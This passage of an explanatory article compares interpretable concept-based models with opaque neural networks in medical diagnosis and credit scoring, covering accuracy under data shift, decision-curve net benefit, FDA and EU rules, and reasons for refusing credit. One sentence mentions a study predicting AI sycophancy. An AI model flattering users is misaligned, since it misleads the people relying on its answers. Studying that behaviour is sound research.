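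Other networks suggest names for the DDxBasis axes after training, by finding medical terms that fit the images at one end of an axis better than those at the other. Not every axis matches a known term, and no clinicians have checked the names without knowing the model's answers. DDxBasis's arithmetic is as transparent as a logistic regression's, but a doctor can't read an axis the way they read "irregular border". The result therefore shows that an additive model can match an opaque one on these images, but not that a model built on a list of named signs can.

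A single score for a sign such as "pigment network" also doesn't record whether the sign lies at the edge of the mole or in the middle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, keep this information by having specialised tools draw a map of each feature, such as brown pigment or the outlines of cell nuclei. A neural network then combines the maps. This method detected tumour tissue with an accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for a standard network trained on the raw images. For telling malignant from benign skin lesions, its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.784 for the standard network. A doctor can inspect the maps, but the neural network that combines them has no coefficients to read.

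### Clinical notes and other text

In Woo and colleagues' haemorrhage study, the notes contained much more information than the structured data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1, a small open language model, to predict haemorrhage directly from the notes. For comparison, they used a version of the same model to extract prespecified features, such as an earlier caesarean or a twin pregnancy, and gave these and the structured data to a logistic regression and to XGBoost.

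| Method | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.65–0.71 |
| Structured data plus extracted features | 0.76–0.78 |
| Language model predicting directly | 0.79–0.80 |

The ranges cover both definitions of haemorrhage and, in the first two rows, both classifiers. The extracted features recovered roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the direct model's gain over a logistic regression on the structured data. The remaining difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). It may understate the accuracy lost by using named features, because the direct model had only the notes, while the others also had the structured data.

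Their cross-validation results help explain the difference. For haemorrhage defined by treatment, the AUC was 0.794 for logistic regression on the extracted features, 0.814 for XGBoost on the same features and 0.844 for the direct model. XGBoost can represent interactions, so a linear second stage accounts for at most about 0.02 of the 0.05 gap. For haemorrhage defined by blood loss, it accounts for about 0.01 of 0.07. Neither gain from XGBoost was statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from information that the features left out or recorded wrongly. The study did not assess calibration, and all the patients came from one health system.

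A model with named concepts can also be more accurate than a language model not trained on the task. In *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract 254 concepts from a medical textbook, such as "the patient exhibits poor memory". GPT-4 then answered yes, no or uncertain for each concept in 7,450 hospital discharge notes. A logistic regression on these answers classified patients as having Alzheimer's, vascular dementia, other dementias or no dementia with an accuracy of 0.72. A logistic regression on sequences of one to three words reached 0.64, and GPT-4 reached 0.48 when asked directly for the diagnosis.

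The comparison with GPT-4 is weak. The regression learned from about 6,700 labelled notes, whereas GPT-4 received only the names of the four categories. Because 47% of the patients had no dementia, a program that always answered "no dementia" would have done about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

The 8-point lead over word sequences is better evidence, since both regressions learned from the same notes. With about 370 test notes, a rough 95% interval for that lead is 1 to 15 points. The word model's strongest signs of "no dementia" included "infant" and "birth", which suggests the comparison group contained newborns. Doctors don't need help telling newborns from dementia patients, so both models could be less accurate on a realistic group.

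Extraction errors probably reduced the dementia model's accuracy. In a check of ten concepts, GPT-4's answers matched human labels 86% of the time, but only 50% of the time for forgetfulness, one of the most relevant concepts. Extraction was also slow and expensive. Answering every question for every note took over 50 days, at a list price of about $240,000. The researchers estimated that they could cut the price to about $7,200 by sending GPT-4 only the notes whose sentences resembled the concept.

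*SAE-Audit* found that its regression on named features was better than DeepSeek-v4-flash, a 2026 model, working alone at predicting whether clinical trials would finish. DeepSeek-v4-flash had no training on past trials, so a current language model fine-tuned on the same protocols would be a harder test. The researchers also fitted the same kind of classifier to the original activations of the network that supplied the features. They found that using autoencoder features instead did not reduce accuracy as long as the values stayed continuous.

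Some outcomes are so noisy that an opaque model can be only slightly more accurate than a transparent one. That may be why the regression in the sycophancy study, with 71.3% accuracy, did about as well as a far larger preference model.

### When the data change

Named concepts can improve accuracy when a network would otherwise learn a shortcut. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths. They then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The standard network was wrong 62.7% of the time, while the joint and independent concept models were each wrong 48.2% of the time. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared on many backgrounds and the extractor was less likely to rely on any one of them. The concept models still made about twice as many errors as they did on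 ordinary photographs.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested the same idea on medical images with a concept model called KnoBo. GPT-4 read passages from PubMed, a database of medical articles, and proposed yes/no questions such as "Is there lung collapse?" Each question was then used to find more passages, which GPT-4 turned into more questions, until there were 150 questions. To train the extractor, a language model read radiologists' reports on a separate set of X-rays and recorded which concepts each report mentioned. GPT-4V wrote captions for the skin lesion images, which had no such reports.

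The final linear layer has a sign prior. A language model states whether each concept should count for (+1) or against (−1) each diagnosis, and training adds the penalty

average of |tanh(w) − s|

where w is a weight, s is the expected sign and tanh squeezes the weight into the range from −1 to 1.

Yang and colleagues built ten datasets with a planted association. In one, images of one class of skin lesion came from a hospital in Barcelona and images of the other class came from a hospital in Vienna. The in-domain test kept this pairing and the out-of-domain test reversed it. The table shows average accuracy over five such datasets for each type of image, and over five other datasets with ordinary random splits. Guessing would give 50% on the tests with a planted association.

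| Test | KnoBo | Fine-tuned opaque network |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same association | 89.7% | 96.7% |
| Chest X-rays, association reversed | 58.8% | 17.0% |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary split | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| Skin lesions, same association | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Skin lesions, association reversed | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Skin lesions, ordinary split | 78.1% | 84.3% |

The opaque network had largely learned to recognise the hospital or another planted cue, so it was wrong on most X-rays when the researchers reversed the association. KnoBo relied on these cues less but still used them. When the cue was the patient's age, KnoBo's accuracy on X-rays with the association reversed was only 38.8%, worse than guessing.

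A complete reversal is much harsher than most real changes, which usually only weaken an association. Suppose the association from training holds for a share h of the patients at a new hospital and is reversed for the rest, and each model keeps its accuracy on both kinds of patient. On chest X-rays, the opaque network's accuracy is then 96.7h + 17.0(1 − h), and KnoBo's is 89.7h + 58.8(1 − h). KnoBo is more accurate when h is below about 86%. For skin lesions, the break-even point is about 70%. With no association, h is 50% and KnoBo is more accurate on both image types.

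That calculation applies to models trained on data with a perfect shortcut. On the ordinary skin datasets, which had no planted shortcut, KnoBo lost 6 points. On ordinary X-rays, it beat the fine-tuned network but came 0.7 points behind a simpler opaque model, a linear classifier on the activations of a fixed network.

Much of KnoBo's advantage seems to come from medical knowledge rather than the bottleneck itself. The researchers also trained an opaque network on the data used for the concept extractor. It reached 55.1% on reversed X-rays, close to KnoBo's 58.8%, but on skin lesions it reached 59.1% to KnoBo's 70.5%. The sign prior made a smaller difference. Removing it lowered the average score across the planted and ordinary tests from 73.7 to 71.7 for X-rays and from 78.2 to 78.1 for skin lesions.

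Adding an opaque residual can undo the benefit. PCBM-h, using KnoBo's list of concepts, was 95.2% accurate on X-rays with the familiar association but only 30.6% accurate when that association was reversed. PCBM-h also used a weaker extractor, so the residual may not be the only cause of the drop. A residual that looks harmless in cross-validation could still make a model fail at another hospital.

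A model with named concepts can still perform better at one site than another, as HACHI's did across the two hospitals in its head-injury reviews. But an additive model can make a shortcut easier to find and remove. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images in a training set and on 5% of the others. When they moved the dots to other lesions in the test images, DDxBasis lost about 25 points of accuracy. One axis, which the naming network labelled "a green dot", accounted for most of the dot's contribution to the melanoma prediction. Deleting that axis raised accuracy on those images from 58.1% to 78.0% without retraining.

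## Choosing between a concept model and an opaque network in medicine and credit

What a hospital would gain or lose by choosing one model over the other depends on how many patients would get a different decision and how bad each kind of mistake is. A gap in accuracy doesn't show that gain or loss. Net benefit combines both factors in a single number.

### Net benefit

The calculation starts with a threshold t, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula is

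net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, TP is the number with the disease whom the model flags, and FP is the number it flags who don't have it. The last factor, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains, converts false positives to the scale of true positives.

Take an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and a threshold of 10%.

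| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model | 68 | 230 | 0.042 |
| Opaque network | 71 | 210 | 0.048 |
| Act on everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Per 1,000 patients, the network finds three more cases than the concept model and causes 20 fewer false alarms. If finding one case is worth nine false alarms, this advantage is equivalent to finding about five more cases with no added false alarms, or to causing 47 fewer false alarms with no change in the cases found.

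A model also has to beat the strategies in the last two rows, and some don't. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk. The AUC can't reveal this kind of miscalibration, which can do harm. For example, a man with a 40% risk who was told it was 4% would probably decline the biopsy.

The threshold has to depend on the stakes of the decision. Vickers and colleagues say that people often mistakenly look for the range of thresholds where a model does best and then recommend acting in that range. They consider thresholds of 2 or 3% too low for prostate biopsies, which are painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin biopsies. At 2%, a missed melanoma counts as much as 49 unnecessary biopsies, so a mole model that misses a few more cancers than another needs far fewer false alarms to make up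 for them. Comparing models at several thresholds is safest. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* compares a full and a reduced model this way, reporting the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5 to 30%.

The invented advantage of five true positives is also uncertain. Suppose the network alone flags 8 patients with the disease and 60 without it, while the concept model alone flags 5 with the disease and 80 without it. A rough 95% interval for the network's advantage then runs from −2 to +13 true positives per 1,000. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should still choose the option with the higher expected benefit. That is reasonable if the choice has to be made today, but a hospital that can wait should test both models on more patients, because the result could easily reverse.

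### What transparency would have to add

The concept model is the better choice here only if its transparency is worth at least as much as avoiding 47 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Doctors could make up that difference by checking the concept values and overruling about a fifth of the 230 false alarms without dismissing any real cases. Catching two missed cases and overruling 29 false alarms would have the same value. Each real case they wrongly dismissed would cancel out nine correct overrulings.

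Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study changed only 22 to 33% of the wrong concept values, so a gain of this size is possible but can't be assumed. Doctors also overrule opaque networks, so a fair comparison requires a study with one group of doctors using the concept model and another using the network.

The time needed to use a model counts too. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case. Suppose the concept model needs a doctor to answer five questions per patient, and the doctor would accept that for 500 patients to find one case. The burden is then 1/500, or 0.002, and subtracting it lowers the concept model's net benefit from 0.042 to 0.040.

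Transparency is partly useful before any patient is involved. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) write, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. HACHI's reviewers found that its first head-injury model relied on diagnoses already recorded in the notes. A net benefit calculated from those notes would have been wrong for any model, including an opaque network that used the leaked diagnoses without anyone noticing.

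### When a concept model is the better choice

The concept model has an advantage when the dataset is small, because a regression on five concepts has only six numbers to estimate and the doctors' knowledge that went into the questions makes up for some of the missing data. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that medical datasets tend to be small, partly because privacy rules make them hard to share. But a linear classifier on the activations of a network trained elsewhere also needs few cases, so the comparison should include one.

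An expected shift in the data between sites is another reason to choose a concept model, as KnoBo's results on reversed associations suggest. Grote describes a network for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. A concept extractor that reads photographs could fail in the same way, so named concepts protect only partly against such shifts.

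The choice also depends on how large the risk of a shift is. Suppose that at a new hospital the invented network would find 64 cases with 260 false alarms, and the concept model 66 with 240. The concept model's net benefit would then be higher by 0.004. Without the shift it is lower by 0.005, so the concept model has the higher expected net benefit only if the chance of such a shift is above about 55%. Labelled data from a few hundred patients at the new hospital would be more useful than a guess at that probability.

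The case for a concept model is strongest when staff can answer the questions themselves, because the model then needs no opaque extractor and staff can even calculate the score on paper. The modeller has to refit the coefficients to the staff's answers before staff use the score.

Concept models also make it easier to correct a single input, such as an old record that wrongly lists a patient as a smoker, as long as the concept scores don't leak. Named features also help where the law requires reasons for a decision, most clearly in credit.

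### When an opaque network is the better choice

A concept list can't include a sign that nobody can name. Grote notes that many diseases have no known biomarkers, and that networks predicting kidney failure or the progression of macular degeneration use so many variables that doctors can't make comparable estimates. In such cases, a short list of concepts would leave out most of what the network uses.

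Sometimes experts can name the signs but the extractor can't detect them. MedSigLIP, for example, mostly failed to recognise the terms for bone-marrow cells. If staff don't have time to assign the values themselves, the transparent regression adds up numbers that are often wrong.

A large gain in accuracy can also justify choosing the network, provided that the gain holds at hospitals that supplied no training data. If the network in the example had found 85 cases with 150 false alarms, its net benefit would have been 0.068. To match that, doctors using the concept model would have to overrule all 230 of its false alarms. The case for the network is stronger still if a prospective trial, in which doctors use it on new patients, has shown that patients do better, while the concept model is supported only by plausible coefficients.

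Grote prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that stays stable across settings to one that performs superbly in some conditions and fails badly in others. He accepts that this may be a value judgment, and that a new network could overturn the claim that interpretable models are equally accurate. He thinks that hybrids, which combine a neural network with readable parts, are likely to compete on the hardest medical tasks, but that simple models such as regressions and decision trees are not. A concept model with a neural extractor is one of these hybrids.

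### The case against requiring transparency

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. In Grote's summary, London's main point is that medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing its mechanism. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. London therefore wants hospitals to judge a model as they would a drug, preferably by randomised trials that measure patient outcomes.

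This argument applies to concept models too. Their coefficients are associations, but people may treat them as causes because the table is easy to read. If a concept model is less accurate and nothing makes up for the difference, some patients will be worse off because their hospital preferred a model its staff could read.

Grote objects that trial results carry over to new settings less reliably for a network than for a drug. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another in the same city, but a network may not. Cinà and colleagues add that a hospital can demand both a trial and an explanation. Trials are also slow and expensive, and a bad model is easier to reject before a trial if it is readable. These are good reasons to prefer the transparent model when the evidence for the two is about equal, but they don't justify requiring every medical model to be transparent.

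In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues made a different argument, aimed at explanations themselves. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanation methods can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but not that these methods help with a single patient. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they fall back on intuition.

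A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network. Cinà and colleagues point out that when a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. Grote describes a more basic failure, found in tests where researchers replaced a trained network with an untrained one, or trained it on shuffled labels, and often got much the same heatmap. In cancer imaging, heatmaps often highlight surgical staples and pen marks, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, which warns that they are most persuasive when they happen to match a doctor's expectations.

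The table shows how far the main objections apply to each approach.

| Objection | Explanation added to a network | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation may not match the calculation | Yes | No for the regression, yes for the extractor |
| A user can't check the reason for one patient | Often, especially for images | Only if the value is hard to verify or leaks |
| Users favour explanations that confirm their views | Yes | Yes |
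| The reasons are associations, not causes | Yes | Yes |
| The choice may cost accuracy | No, the network is unchanged | Yes, if the concept model is less accurate |

The most important difference is in the second row. A dermatologist can check the claim "Irregular border: yes" against the photograph, whereas a coloured region doesn't correspond to a definite claim. Cinà and colleagues make the same point about patient records, where a value such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. But such a check can't detect leakage, so Ghassemi and colleagues' objection still applies to a leaky score.

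Human bias affects both approaches, and experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that seeing a model's coefficients can make people worse at spotting its mistakes. Cinà and colleagues reply that researchers also misuse p-values, and that the remedy is training. Training may help, but then transparency benefits only users who have learned to use it.

### Simple scores and clinical reporting

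Doctors already use many models with few inputs. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the best known, including EuroSCORE II for heart surgery, the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures caused by osteoporosis. These scores use information that clinics usually have, and other researchers have tested them on many groups of patients. Clinicians also value ease of use, which is partly why they chose TIMI over more accurate scores for coronary disease.

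A risk model can appeal to doctors even when they can't read its coefficients. FRAX's developers have never published its full equations, so a doctor enters the answers on a website or a device and receives a risk estimate. Doctors trust it because it is familiar and well tested, which fits London's argument better than the case for transparency.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. It covers regression and machine learning alike. Several items are especially important for a concept model:

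- how and when someone measured each predictor, and whether that person knew the outcome
- the qualifications of whoever assessed any predictor that requires judgment
- the full model, in enough detail for others to make predictions for new patients
- what to do when an input is missing or of poor quality
- whether users must handle the inputs themselves, and what expertise they need

A table of coefficients doesn't satisfy the third item for a concept model, because other people can't reproduce the predictions without the extractor. The researchers also need to provide the extractor's weights or, if the extractor is a language model, its exact version and prompts. An opaque network can satisfy the same item, because the checklist allows code or an online interface in place of a formula. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist doesn't measure quality, so a complete report can still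 describe a bad model.

### US rules for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies a 2016 law that exempts some software for clinicians. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

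1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Transparency helps only with the fourth criterion. Software that turns a photograph of a mole into concept values analyses a medical image, so it fails the first criterion however clearly it displays its coefficients. A model that uses a doctor's own answers, or concepts from clinical notes, is more likely to pass. Software that fails a criterion isn't banned, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

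For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The maker of an opaque network could supply all of this, since the list does not include coefficients. A concept model can also show a doctor the five answers behind a patient's score, which the doctor can check against the notes.

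Even that may not be enough in an emergency. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the new guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as impossible to review independently. A summary in the National Law Review describes time pressure and the level of automation only as factors the agency will consider. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". A model that helps an emergency doctor decide whether to scan a child's head could fail this test even with only five concepts, because the doctor may not have time to review them.

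The FDA previously expected software to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

### Giving reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have a more direct duty to explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* recounts that Congress wanted people to learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently, not just that they had failed to meet a lender's standards. The regulation requires the principal reasons to be specific, so a lender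 can't just write that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", in the wording quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum. The sample notice that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 still has a section for the principal reasons, which lenders must always complete.

A lender can calculate the reasons directly from an additive score. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows several methods. One is to compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and give the largest shortfalls as the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 215 and an applicant scores 150. The last column shows the distance from the maximum, which is a different calculation.

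| Feature | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Points below maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 55 | 40 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 220 | 70 | 175 |

The notice would list high use of existing credit, a short time in the current job and a short credit history. If the lender instead counted points below the maximum, short credit history would come first and missed payments third, although this applicant has a better payment record than people the lender barely accepted. The reasons depend on the comparison group as well as the model, so the lender has to choose that group before ranking them.

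In a logistic regression for default, the same calculation is

shortfall for feature j = bj × (cj − mj)

where cj is the applicant's value and mj is the average in the comparison group. The shortfalls add up exactly to the difference in log-odds. With an opaque network, a lender would need a separate method to divide the score among the inputs, and would have to show that the result describes the factors the network really used.

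Overlapping features can still distort the list of reasons. If "balance close to the limit" and "high card use" each lowered an applicant's score by 20 points, both would rank below a short time in the job, which lowered it by 25, even though they describe one problem that lowered it by 40. A lender should combine such features before choosing the reasons. Acting on a stated reason may also improve the score without making the applicant more likely to repay, for example if they move debt to a new card.

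### Concepts from loan applications

Some lenders also have text written by applicants, which researchers have turned into named features. In *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money* (2011), Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia studied loan requests on Prosper, a website where individuals lend to each other. They counted the claims borrowers made about their identity, such as being trustworthy or successful. Borrowers who made more claims were more likely to get a loan but less likely to repay it.

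In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) used computers to analyse more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper. Adding the text of the requests to the usual financial and demographic data improved predictions of default. Borrowers who later defaulted wrote more often about their families, God and hardship, and were more likely to plead for help.

These findings show how named features can expose a legal problem. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of religion or marital status, so a coefficient for "mentions God" should alarm any lender. A network trained on the same text could learn the association without anyone noticing. Deleting the named feature doesn't fully solve the problem, because other words may carry the same information. Applicants could also change their wording once they knew the reasons for a refusal, which would weaken the association with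 default.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It also covers many medical devices that contain AI. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Organisations that use these systems must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

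These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The EU AI Act doesn't require any particular type of model. A lender could meet the duty on interpretable output with an opaque network, good documentation and trained staff, though a short list of named features would make this easier. The duties on data and human oversight also apply to a concept model, and its concept extractor is likely to need most of the compliance work.

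### Using both models

A hospital can pair a concept model with an opaque network, using one as a second reader for the other. Research on mammograms already uses networks as second readers, and Grote describes one that acts as a peer to the radiologist.

In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the two models disagree about 153, of whom 13 have the disease and 140 don't. The table shows four ways to use the models.

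| Rule | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 71 | 210 | 0.048 |
| Act if either model flags the patient | 76 | 290 | 0.044 |
| Act only if both flag the patient | 63 | 150 | 0.046 |
| Specialist decides when they disagree | 73.4 | 178 | 0.054 |

The last row assumes that the specialist correctly classifies 80% of the disputed patients in each group. Specialist review then beats the network alone, which neither automatic rule does, but it requires 153 extra reviews. At 60% accuracy, the net benefit would fall to about 0.048, so the specialist would add nothing.

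The concept model's coefficients still fully explain its score, but they don't explain the decision when the network gives a different result and a specialist decides. The hospital should record which patients this happened to, and a doctor shouldn't tell them that the concept score was the reason for their treatment.

A residual term affects the claim of transparency more, because it enters every prediction. One safeguard is to limit its size. If the residual can change the log-odds by at most 0.5 in either direction, it can multiply or divide the odds by no more than 1.65. A patient whose named concepts give a risk of 10% would then have a final risk between 6.3% and 15.5%. This limit is useful for patients far from the decision threshold, but for patients near it the residual can still change the decision.

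The hospital can monitor the residual by counting how often it changes a decision and comparing sites. A sudden rise at one site may mean that the residual has picked up which scanner was used or a local way of writing notes. The hospital can then accurately say that named concepts determine the risk to within a stated factor and that unnamed information changed, for example, 4% of decisions, but it can't call the whole model transparent.

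If even a small residual from the network pushes a loan applicant below the pass mark, the lender can't fully explain the refusal using named features. The lender could use the network only to approve applicants whom the regression would have rejected, but the remaining refusals would still depend partly on the network's assessment.

Using the network only during development leaves transparency intact. Grote separates discovery, where a complex model can suggest new patterns, from use, where a simpler model can replace it once researchers know which patterns matter. If the network beats the concept model on a group of patients, the modeller can study that group to look for a missing question. Once someone has found and named the missing sign, the modeller can add a question about it to the concept model, and the network has no part in any patient's prediction.
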